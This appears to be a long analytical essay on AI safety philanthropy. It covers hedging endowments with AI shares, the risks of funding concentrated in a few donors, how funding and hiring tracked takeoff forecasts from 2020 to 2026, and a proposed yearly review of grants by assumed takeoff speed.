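Buyers who know that a share might crash will already pay less for it, so the risk alone isn't a reason to sell. If a share has a 10% chance of losing 80% of its value, it breaks even on average if it gains about 9% in the other cases. A funder also needs to know what the money would achieve after a crash compared with after a boom.

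### An endowment in a boom and in a crash

Suppose an endowment worth 100 holds some AI shares and keeps the rest in cash. The shares either double in a boom or fall 80% in a crash.

| Held in AI shares | After a boom | After a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 180 (160 + 20) | 36 (16 + 20) |
| 20 | 120 (40 + 80) | 84 (4 + 80) |

The shares break even on average if the boom has a probability of 4/9, or about 44%, since a 44% chance of gaining 100% then balances a 56% chance of losing 80%. Both endowments are worth 100 on average at that probability, so the choice between them depends only on whether the money is more useful with the boom or without it.

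Mission hedging means holding assets that pay most when a funder most needs money. For example, a charity that fights climate change might buy oil shares so that it has the most money in the years when oil companies sell the most. For AI safety, the argument is that a boom in AI shares means takeoff is near, which is when money is most useful.

The rule for splitting a budget also gives the best holding. With logarithmic returns, a funder who puts w of its 100 into AI shares should choose w to make this as large as possible:

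p₁ × k₁ × ln(100 + w) + p₂ × k₂ × ln(100 − 0.8 × w)

p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of a boom and a crash, and k₁ and k₂ measure how much good 1% more money does in each. The solution is w = 225a − 100, where a = p₁k₁ / (p₁k₁ + p₂k₂). The table sets p₁ to its break-even value of 4/9. In the last column, other funders hold 240 of their 300 in AI shares.

| k in a boom ÷ k in a crash | Best share in AI for the whole field | Best AI holding for one funder with 100 |
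|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 38% | 0 |
| 3 | 59% | 0 |
| 4 | 71% | 46 |
| 5 | 80% | 80 |

Holding 80% of a fund in AI shares makes sense only if extra money does five times as much good in a boom as in a crash, while holding 20% needs a ratio of only about 1.4. If other funders already own a lot of AI shares, a new funder should own none until the ratio passes about three, because the others would be poor in a crash and its cash would do more good then. These results change if the funder thinks the market has mispriced the shares. A funder who gave the boom a 60% chance should hold 35% even if money were equally useful in both cases.

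### Which takeoff the shares would pay for

A ratio as high as five is hard to justify. AI shares are the best hedge for an intermediate takeoff, when investors can see AI improving, donors have time to sell, and a funder can use the proceeds to buy AI labor for safety research. In a fast takeoff inside one company, the share price might not move until the takeoff was nearly over. Even if it moved earlier, donors would need months to sell the shares and make grants. In the earlier illustration, a dollar held in reserve was worth only 20 cents in a fast takeoff, so doubling it would give 40 cents. A boom might also raise the price of AI labor.

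After a crash, companies would probably build fewer data centers, and takeoff would probably come later and be slower. Long projects such as new institutions would then have time to matter, and they would still need money for salaries every year.

Some crashes would leave the danger in place. Chen raises the possibility that the government shuts down Anthropic in favor of a rival's chatbot. Anthropic's donors would then lose most of their money while another company continued toward takeoff. Successful safety policy could also cause a crash. If governments agreed to slow AI down, AI shares would probably fall just as the safety field gained more time to use money well. Funders who hold those shares therefore have a financial incentive against the success of their own campaigns, even if they don't act on it.

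Mission hedging gives no reason to hold one company's shares in particular. On November 23 the Nasdaq rose roughly 6% after Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reinstated its chief executive, while Anthropic's shares fell 1.4%. A mixture of AI developers, chipmakers and data center owners would still rise in a general boom and lose much less if one company failed. For most funders, an AI allocation closer to 20% than to 80%, spread across many companies, seems reasonable. Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake is within that range, but Anthropic's fund and the OpenAI Foundation each depend almost wholly on one company.

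### The case for concentration

Concentrated funding has helped the field in some ways. Berger told Smith that AI safety seemed much stranger ten years ago, and that his colleagues funded it because an unlikely event with enormous consequences deserved attention. He thinks those early bets have turned out well. A group of funders who needed to agree might never have made them. He added that government institutes have struggled to keep staff, while philanthropy can train people whom regulators could later hire. A large funder can also develop expertise that small ones can't afford and decide quickly, as Coefficient Giving did with the mathematics institute.

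Berger is defending his own organization, and one success is weak evidence for concentration, which would also have magnified a bad early bet. He seems to accept some of this, since he said in July that Coefficient Giving may grow a lot but he doesn't expect it to play an "overwhelmingly dominant role".

One of Chen's commenters suggested that losing donors' money in a crash might not matter much, because funding would be worth much less if AI stalled. This is a real argument for holding AI shares, and the ratio in the table reflects it. But it assumes that the stall is general, and it doesn't account for what happens to people already counting on the money.

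The collapse of FTX shows the problem. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum recalled that Bankman-Fried's money had perhaps doubled the funding for AI safety, and that people quit well-paid jobs to start organizations. Within months the money was gone, and the extra people were competing for what was left. Shorb thinks effective altruists have since learned not to depend too heavily on one funder. A crash in Anthropic's shares could repeat this on a larger scale if grantees hire on the basis of pledges before donors can sell their shares.

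Relying on a single funder also affects what people are willing to say. One contributor to *The funding conversation we left unfinished* had spoken to Bankman-Fried and, even after the crash, didn't want to insult him in case he regained his influence. Safety groups that depend on money from Anthropic's staff may find it just as hard to criticize Anthropic.

### Remedies and what they cost

A large funder can give independent regrantors budgets to spend without its approval. Coefficient Giving, for instance, could give ten people $12 million each, about a tenth of its AI safety money in total. Qualified regrantors would be hard to find, since by one count only 30 to 60 people in the world do serious evaluation of AI safety grants. They would also make some bad grants that a second reader would have caught. And they would make the funder's bets less likely to fail together only if they disagreed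 with it about something important. For example, ten former Coefficient Giving employees who all expect takeoff in 2028 would mostly repeat its choices.

Funders with opposed views would do more to keep bets from failing together. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* argues that a ruthless, misaligned superintelligence would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe, and puts the danger from AI's other problems in the low tens of percent. Its strategy is therefore to fund only work that might prevent or delay such a system. A funder who agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will change the world over decades would fund resilience instead. If one of these funders is badly wrong, the other's grants may still be useful. But they could also cancel each other out, for example if one funded a campaign to restrict powerful models and the other funded a campaign against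 it. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the grants it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, so funders who differ from it have good opportunities.

Donors can reduce their exposure by selling shares in stages on a fixed schedule. Suppose the endowment with 80 in AI shares sells 20 every six months. If the crash comes after two sales, it has 68 left instead of 36. If the boom comes at that point, it has 140 instead of 180. A schedule also helps donors sell even when they are optimistic. When Anthropic's staff had a chance to sell some shares in April, so many kept theirs that buyers couldn't get as many as they wanted. So far, anyone who sold in April has given up a large gain.

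Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds 847 million shares, compared with the 980 million sold in the whole listing, so selling them quickly would push the price down. The fund may also become more exposed over time, because Anthropic's board can add another 2% of the company's shares each time the company's value rises by 50% over a baseline. Until the lockups end, most staff and founders can't sell shares to reduce their risk. In the meantime, grantees can protect themselves by asking for several years' funding in cash and by not hiring on the basis of money that has only been pledged.

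The cheapest remedy is a list of what each grant assumes about takeoff. This invented portfolio of $40 million looks well balanced by speed.

| Grant | $ million | Takeoff it assumes | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for evaluators inside AI companies | 10 | Fast | Companies give outsiders access |
| Pilot of safety research by AI systems | 8 | Intermediate | Companies give outsiders access |
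| Team that investigates AI accidents | 10 | Any | Companies give outsiders access |
| Training for future regulators | 6 | Slow | Governments want to regulate |
| Draft of a licensing law | 6 | Slow | Governments want to regulate |

If companies stopped giving outsiders access, $28 million of the $40 million would achieve little. This could easily happen, because the companies' promises to admit outside evaluators are voluntary. Sorting the grants by takeoff speed would not have revealed the problem. The funder should remove one assumption at a time and add up the grants that would still be useful. It can also add a column listing each grantee's other funders and whether their money comes from AI shares.

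Filling in the list takes perhaps an hour per grant, and grantmakers are short of time. They will also tend to write down the assumptions they have already thought of, so someone who didn't recommend the grants should fill in the last column. If more than half the money depends on one assumption, the next grant should go to work that doesn't depend on it, even if that work looks slightly less promising on its own.

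## Checking whether money and hiring followed the forecasts

A funder that has listed the assumptions behind each grant can also check whether its grants change when its forecasts do. A rougher check is possible for the whole field, because some funders publish yearly totals and volunteers have tried to count the people who work on AI safety.

Money for AI safety has grown greatly since 2020, mostly in the last two years, while forecasters came to expect advanced AI sooner. This growth is weak evidence that anyone acted on a forecast of takeoff speed, because funders could have spent more on everything without changing how they divided money between fast and slow takeoff scenarios.

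### What to look for

If funders followed takeoff forecasts, the mix of work they pay for would change soon after the forecasts did, and in the direction the new forecasts imply. A higher probability of fast takeoff should move money toward tools that companies can adopt at once, evaluators with access to internal models, and emergency plans. A higher probability of slow takeoff should move it toward student training, new institutions, and long research programs.

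Changes in total spending can hide such a shift or be mistaken for one. Suppose a funder uses the leverage figures of 3, 2 and 1 from the earlier example and raises its credence in a fast takeoff from 30% to 38%, leaving 33% for an intermediate takeoff and 29% for a slow one. With logarithmic returns, the best share for fast takeoff rises from 44% to 55%. On a budget of $351 million, that moves about $37 million to fast-takeoff work. If the budget instead grew to $1 billion and the funder's estimates stayed the same, fast-takeoff work would gain about $285 million. Grantees would notice the $285 million increase far more, although only the $37 million shift responds to a forecast.

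New commitments are a better guide than money paid out, because payments partly reflect old opinions. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) committed $11 million over five years to a university center, before most of the published takeoff forecasts existed.

### The record from 2020 to 2026

The figures below come from different sources and cover different things, so most of them can't be joined into one series.

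| Year | Money | People | Takeoff forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | No comparable total; about $40 million from effective altruist donors in 2019 | No comparable count | Cotra's forecast covers timelines only |
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy gives about $400 million to all causes | No comparable count | Christiano about 30% fast; a guess of 80% for Yudkowsky |
| 2022 | Open Philanthropy gives over $650 million to all causes; FTX's fund gives about $32 million to AI safety by August | About 300 technical and 100 other staff | No major change |
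| 2023 | Open Philanthropy gives about $46 million to AI safety, Tallinn's fund about $30 million | No comparable count | Davidson about 25% fast |
| 2024 | Coefficient Giving commits $168 million, with $46 million for technical research | No comparable count | No major change |
| 2025 | $351 million, with $157 million for technical research | About 600 technical and 500 other staff | Fast takeoff gets more attention in spring; a slower model follows in December |
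| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | No comparable count | Timelines shorten, speed changes little |

Most of the jump from $46 million in 2023 to $168 million in 2024 comes from a difference in what the figures cover rather than real growth. The 2023 figure comes from one category of a public grants database, while the 2024 figure covers technical safety, security and field-building. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, said that grantmaking on catastrophic risks had not yet increased much. Coefficient Giving doesn't mention policy grants when it describes the later totals, so it is unclear whether they are included.

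Coefficient Giving's AI grants did grow in 2025. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* had earlier fitted a straight line to the funder's past AI grants and extrapolated it to $105 million for 2025 in 2020 dollars, or about $130 million in 2025 dollars. The funder spent more than that on technical research alone. The line fitted past grants only loosely, so the error is not surprising, but it does show how sharply the funder's grants rose above their earlier trend.

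### How the mix changed

Technical research rose from about 27% of Coefficient Giving's AI total in 2024 (46 of 168) to 45% in 2025 (157 of 351), assuming the smaller figures are part of the larger ones. A funder who had become more worried about a fast takeoff might well make that change, because an experiment can produce something useful sooner than a training program can.

However, the timing doesn't fit, because the call for proposals behind much of the increase was already open on March 6, 2025, a month before *AI 2027* appeared. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger attributed the increase to better AI systems, which had made it easier to study safety by experiment. As a result, the field was limited more by money and people than by a lack of useful research directions. This is a reason to think additional funding could achieve more, and it would hold at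 any takeoff speed.

The mix of people changed in the opposite direction. By one volunteer's count, people doing policy, governance and other non-technical work rose from a quarter of the field in 2022 to 45% in 2025. This fits a growing belief in slow takeoff, which was popular among forecasters around 2023, but part of the rise may instead reflect governments' response after ChatGPT made AI a political subject. About 190 of the 489 non-technical staff on the 2025 list work at organizations founded in 2023 or later, and nearly half of those 190 are at three new government bodies: the UK institute, the European AI Office and the US testing center.

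The count also roughly divides the field by type of research. The three organizations classed as evaluators, METR, Apollo Research and the technical side of the UK institute, all date from 2023. Together they had about 100 technical staff in 2025, a sixth of the technical field. Groups working on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an idealized agent should reason, had only eight people left after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute stopped that work in 2024. Funders encouraged the growth in evaluation work. Open Philanthropy spent roughly $50 million on technical safety in 2024, and about $25 million of that went to better tests of what AI agents can do, according to its *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*.

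Evaluators are useful in both fast and slow takeoffs, so their growth doesn't show which scenario funders had in mind. The decline of agent foundations is easier to explain by the success of large language models, which gave researchers real systems to study.

These counts are rough. The 2022 and 2025 figures used different lists of organizations. An academic pointed out that the count covers people at organizations that call themselves AI safety groups, and misses many university researchers who do the same work under another name. The count is also too high in places. It includes 25 people at one Cambridge center, but a member of the center thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on transformative AI. The shift toward non-technical work is large enough that it is probably real despite these errors, but its measured size may be wrong.

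### Other reasons the money moved

Funders' wealth explains some of the record on spending and hiring. Open Philanthropy's assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because Moskovitz still held a lot of Meta stock, and had recovered only half of the loss by early 2024. Open Philanthropy had earlier said that a shortage of good projects, not money, had limited its spending on long-term risks, which received about 30% of its total spending through 2022. After its assets fell, it had to weigh those risks directly against global health, and it roughly doubled its bar for global health grants.

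The collapse of FTX, by contrast, was a reason to give more. Open Philanthropy had expected FTX's Future Fund to give tens of billions of dollars to reducing catastrophic risks, an expectation Berger called very wrong in hindsight. After the collapse, he cut his estimate of the field's future funding by more than half, which under logarithmic returns more than doubled the value of the next dollar. Open Philanthropy lifted a pause on new commitments in early 2023, but it also raised its bar for these grants to avoid the extravagance of the FTX years, and it spent 2023 mainly on hiring.

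This is a good example of a funder basing an allocation on an estimate, but the estimate was about other people's money. The argument didn't depend on takeoff speed, and it supported work on every catastrophic risk.

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made AI policy more tractable, since governments began holding summits and writing laws. It also drew criticism that Open Philanthropy had too much influence. Berger said the rapid advances led him to expect more transformative results from AI, which made preventing bad ones more important. He said some colleagues at Open Philanthropy were less surprised because they had already expected such breakthroughs.

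Donors' own preferences mattered as well. By March 2024, Tuna and Moskovitz were more involved in decisions that staff would until recently have made alone. Todd reported that Good Ventures stopped funding many think tanks in the same period. This probably reduced preparation for a slow takeoff, in which national laws and parties have time to influence the outcome, though nobody seems to have intended that effect.

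The mix can also change because funders grow at different rates. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $35 million in 2025 and will give about $30 million in 2026, while Coefficient Giving goes from about $400 million to $1 billion. The fund's giving therefore falls from about 9% of Coefficient Giving's to 3%. If the speed limits and off-switches that interest Tallinn suit a takeoff that governments have time to regulate, projects on them may now get a smaller share of the field's money, even if no one has changed their mind.

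Biosecurity funding is a partial check on how much of the recent growth comes from AI forecasts. Coefficient Giving committed $30 million to biosecurity in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and over $150 million in the first part of 2026. That is at least a fivefold increase, compared with about sixfold for AI. Coefficient Giving is also giving more to global health and farm animal welfare this year. Growth across these areas suggests a common cause, such as richer donors who want to give faster. The comparison is imperfect because AI could help people design biological weapons, so shorter AI timelines are also a reason to fund biosecurity.

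### How long the response took

Open Philanthropy took about two years after ChatGPT's release to expand its technical grants. Berger wrote in March 2025 that the 2024 rate of spending had been "too slow". He blamed difficulty hiring qualified senior people, disappointing results from earlier technical grants, and slowness to notice that better AI was making technical research more useful. Open Philanthropy had searched for an experienced outsider to lead the work but failed to find one. For years, no one was clearly responsible for security against the theft of AI models, although staff had recognized early that it was important.

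Peter Favaloro, who eventually took over the technical grants, described the same shortage of staff. He added that when his team looked for what it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. These two problems make each other worse, since a funder without technical staff can't help people turn ideas into projects.

Others had noticed the gap between belief and spending. In a 2023 discussion, a grant evaluator reasoned that a community with $10 billion and ten years until advanced AI could reasonably spend $1 billion a year, but guessed it was spending $100 million to $200 million. Coefficient Giving alone is reaching that figure three years later.

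Staffing takes even longer to adjust than funding. In 2019 Open Philanthropy granted $250,000 to a student side project that trained software engineers in AI safety. The first cohort had five fellows. The program, now called MATS, runs several cohorts a year of around 100 researchers each and reports that over 80% of its alumni work in the field. A funder who concluded in 2026 that takeoff would be slow and set up a similar program might not see comparable numbers until the early 2030s.

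In one case, funding came before most forecasts changed. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, and in 2016 Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, which was a bold estimate then. A funder doesn't need to think an outcome is likely to act early if the stakes are large and few others are spending. Some of today's organizations exist because of this early money.

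More recently, plans have changed within weeks. In his March 2026 letter, Berger warned that Coefficient Giving's AI giving might not increase dramatically this year, because its staff might spend their time starting organizations that would grow in 2027 and 2028. By May, the organization expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Forecasters shortened their timelines in April, but Good Ventures was already eager to give faster in March, so the timing doesn't show whether the new forecasts caused the increase.

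### The reasons funders give

Shorter timelines are now one of the main reasons funders give for spending more. In a September 2026 post, Coefficient Giving gives two reasons, the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years and the likely wave of new donors. The head of its catastrophic-risk grantmaking says her timelines shortened because of rapid progress in AI abilities, the rise of coding agents, AI companies' revenue and her daily use of AI, but she doesn't mention takeoff speed.

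The explanations of earlier changes don't either. The 2022 review gave falling assets and more mature opportunities as reasons to reconsider the budget. Berger's 2024 account added FTX and public attention, and his 2025 account added more productive research. EA Funds said its new transformative AI fund would drop most biosecurity and nuclear work because it saw fewer opportunities and had little expertise in those fields.

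*Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Berger and Oehlsen, comes closest. One sentence says that AI may soon automate software engineering, and that early modeling suggests a feedback loop could then greatly accelerate further progress. This is the usual argument for a fast takeoff, but Berger and Oehlsen present it as new evidence of risk and don't connect it to a change in the balance of grants.

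Coefficient Giving has almost certainly considered the question. Cotra wrote her 2020 forecast and Davidson his 2023 takeoff forecast while on its staff, and it has invited proposals for research on takeoff speeds. The missing step seems to be turning research into grants. Davidson, Cotra and another senior AI strategist, Joe Carlsmith, left during 2025. Berger wrote afterwards that a good theoretical paper is a long way from a funding plan, and that rebuilding a research team to inform grantmaking might be a priority for 2026.

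A funder's stated reason for a change also doesn't always predict the direction of that change. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving responded to shorter timelines by putting more effort into creating new organizations, and closed a call for proposals to free up staff. The lead times discussed earlier would suggest the opposite, since existing groups can use money sooner. Coefficient Giving chose this approach because nobody had sent good applications to fill some important gaps. That is sensible if the gaps are serious enough, but an outsider who saw only the grants would probably have guessed that the funder's timelines had lengthened.

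Public explanations are also incomplete, since grantmakers may often discuss takeoff speed in private but leave it out of posts for a wider audience. Still, the memo Coefficient Giving wanted its new chief of staff to write was about its bet on short timelines, which suggests that people there also think mainly in terms of timelines rather than takeoff speed.

### Beliefs without plans

Some people changed their minds about takeoff but didn't know what to do differently. In 2021, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that he had believed for years in a fast takeoff that would leave one project in control, and that this belief had given him concrete ideas about what to fund. He was now at least half persuaded that takeoff would be slow, with many competing projects, and had much less idea what to do in that case.

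The replies show why the mix of work might not respond to such a change. The questioner worried most about competition, because a trillion-dollar company would be harder to persuade than a small laboratory to spend an extra 10% on safety. Another person replied that a slow takeoff would probably bring small accidents first, which would scare customers and regulators into demanding safety.

A researcher then argued that technical alignment work is a top priority in both fast and slow takeoffs because it lowers the alignment tax, the extra time, money and computing needed to build a safe system instead of an unsafe one. In a fast takeoff, a low tax helps a careful project finish ahead of a careless one. In a slow takeoff, it makes it easier to persuade every company to build safe systems. Many companies might accept 1% more training time, but few would accept a hundred times as much computing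 and three more years of tests. If he is right, a funder should sometimes keep its technical grants the same when its takeoff forecast changes, so an unchanged mix of grants would not prove that it had ignored the forecast.

The questioner expected the best technical work to shift from agent foundations toward neural networks if takeoff were slow. Staffing later shifted that way. But the researcher had already warned him that he might be confusing takeoff speed with two other beliefs, that today's methods will lead to advanced AI and that it will arrive soon. Either belief is enough to favor work on neural networks.

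In 2026 a grantmaker who funds alternatives to meat put the chance of transformative AI within five years at between 25% and 60%. He complained that grantmakers outside catastrophic risk were preparing eagerly for new donations but hardly at all for AI itself. If AI sped up research on cultivated meat, for example, laws against selling it would hold it back more than laboratory problems would, so lobbying would deserve a larger share of grants today. He compared the situation to 2023 and 2024, when global health and climate funders gave too little thought to a roughly even chance that Trump would win and cut their programs.

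He was only about 70% confident, and there is some evidence against him. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call from Coefficient Giving for $10 million to $30 million of work on health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI, especially in poorer countries. The call covers research, policy and field-building but excludes new AI tools. That would be 1% to 3% of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed to all causes in 2025. This is a real response, but a small one for someone who takes even a 25% chance seriously.

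### How far the record can be trusted

The record is fairly good evidence that AI safety spending rose after people came to expect advanced AI sooner, and that hiring was the main source of delay. It is poor evidence of how much of the rise those expectations caused, because donors were also getting richer or more willing to give. One funder supplies most of the money, so the record mostly reflects one organization's decisions, which is too few cases to separate causes that occurred at the same time.

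Outsiders can't run the takeoff test properly, because no funder publishes its grants by takeoff speed. Substitutes, such as comparing grants for technical research with grants for policy, are crude, because a law that takes effect in a month helps in a fast takeoff while a ten-year research program on neural networks doesn't. Public databases are also becoming less complete. Open Philanthropy said in 2025 that its database generally left out grants by its other donors, who supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024, and that it might abandon the database. A funder has all of this information about its own grants, so it can run the test itself.

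### A yearly review

The review needs one person for a week or two, and it should happen on the same date each year so that staff can't delay it until a forecast suits them.

1. Write down credences and leverage for the three takeoff speeds before looking at the year's grants. Calculate the target shares from them, allowing for other funders' money.
2. Tag each grant made during the year with the share of its value that depends on each speed. An evaluator might be 40% fast, 40% intermediate and 20% slow. Someone who didn't recommend the grant should do this. Ten minutes for each of the 226 grants that Coefficient Giving listed publicly for 2025 would take about 38 hours.
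3. Add a separate tag for when the grant assumes takeoff will start. Otherwise a move toward early AI can look like a move toward fast takeoff.
4. Record why the mix changed since last year, choosing among takeoff forecasts, timelines, money, staff, available projects and donors' wishes.
5. Compare the totals with the target, and act only if the gap is large.

The threshold in the last step can come from the earlier example, where the best split is 44% for fast takeoff, 44% for intermediate and 12% for slow. If fast takeoff gets ten points too little and intermediate takeoff gets the difference, this wastes about 2% of the budget. A gap of 15 points wastes about 5%, and one of 20 points about 10%. A ten-point shortfall wastes more when the share is small. Cutting slow takeoff from 12% to 2% and dividing the difference between the other two wastes about 11%. A reasonable rule is therefore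 to rebalance when a share is more than ten points from its target or less than half of it.

This rule also keeps a funder from reacting to every new forecast. With the example's leverage figures, the funder's credence in a fast takeoff would have to rise from 30% to about 39% to move the target by ten percentage points.

Suppose a funder committed $100 million last year: $30 million to fast takeoff, $55 million to intermediate and $15 million to slow. Its new credences give a target split of 55/32/14, so fast takeoff is 25 percentage points short. If the funder has $150 million for next year, it would have to spend about $106 million on fast takeoff, $24 million on intermediate and $20 million on slow for the two years combined to match the target.

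Closing half the gap is safer, and would mean about $76 million, $53 million and $21 million. Published views of takeoff can reverse quickly, as the AI Futures Project's did between April and December 2025. A funder who had moved everything in spring would have started moving it back in winter, after its grantees had hired people for the first plan. Rebalancing with new money also lets existing grantees finish their work.

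The funder should then check how long its own response takes. If it changed its credences in January and its new commitments still haven't moved a year later, it should be able to tell from its log of reasons whether it lacked staff, found no suitable projects or never acted on the new forecast. The remedy depends on the reason. More grantmakers would solve a staff shortage, and helping to start new organizations might solve a shortage of projects.

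Large funders could publish three totals a year, one for each takeoff speed, without naming any grants. Smaller donors now have to guess these totals when deciding where their money would add the most.
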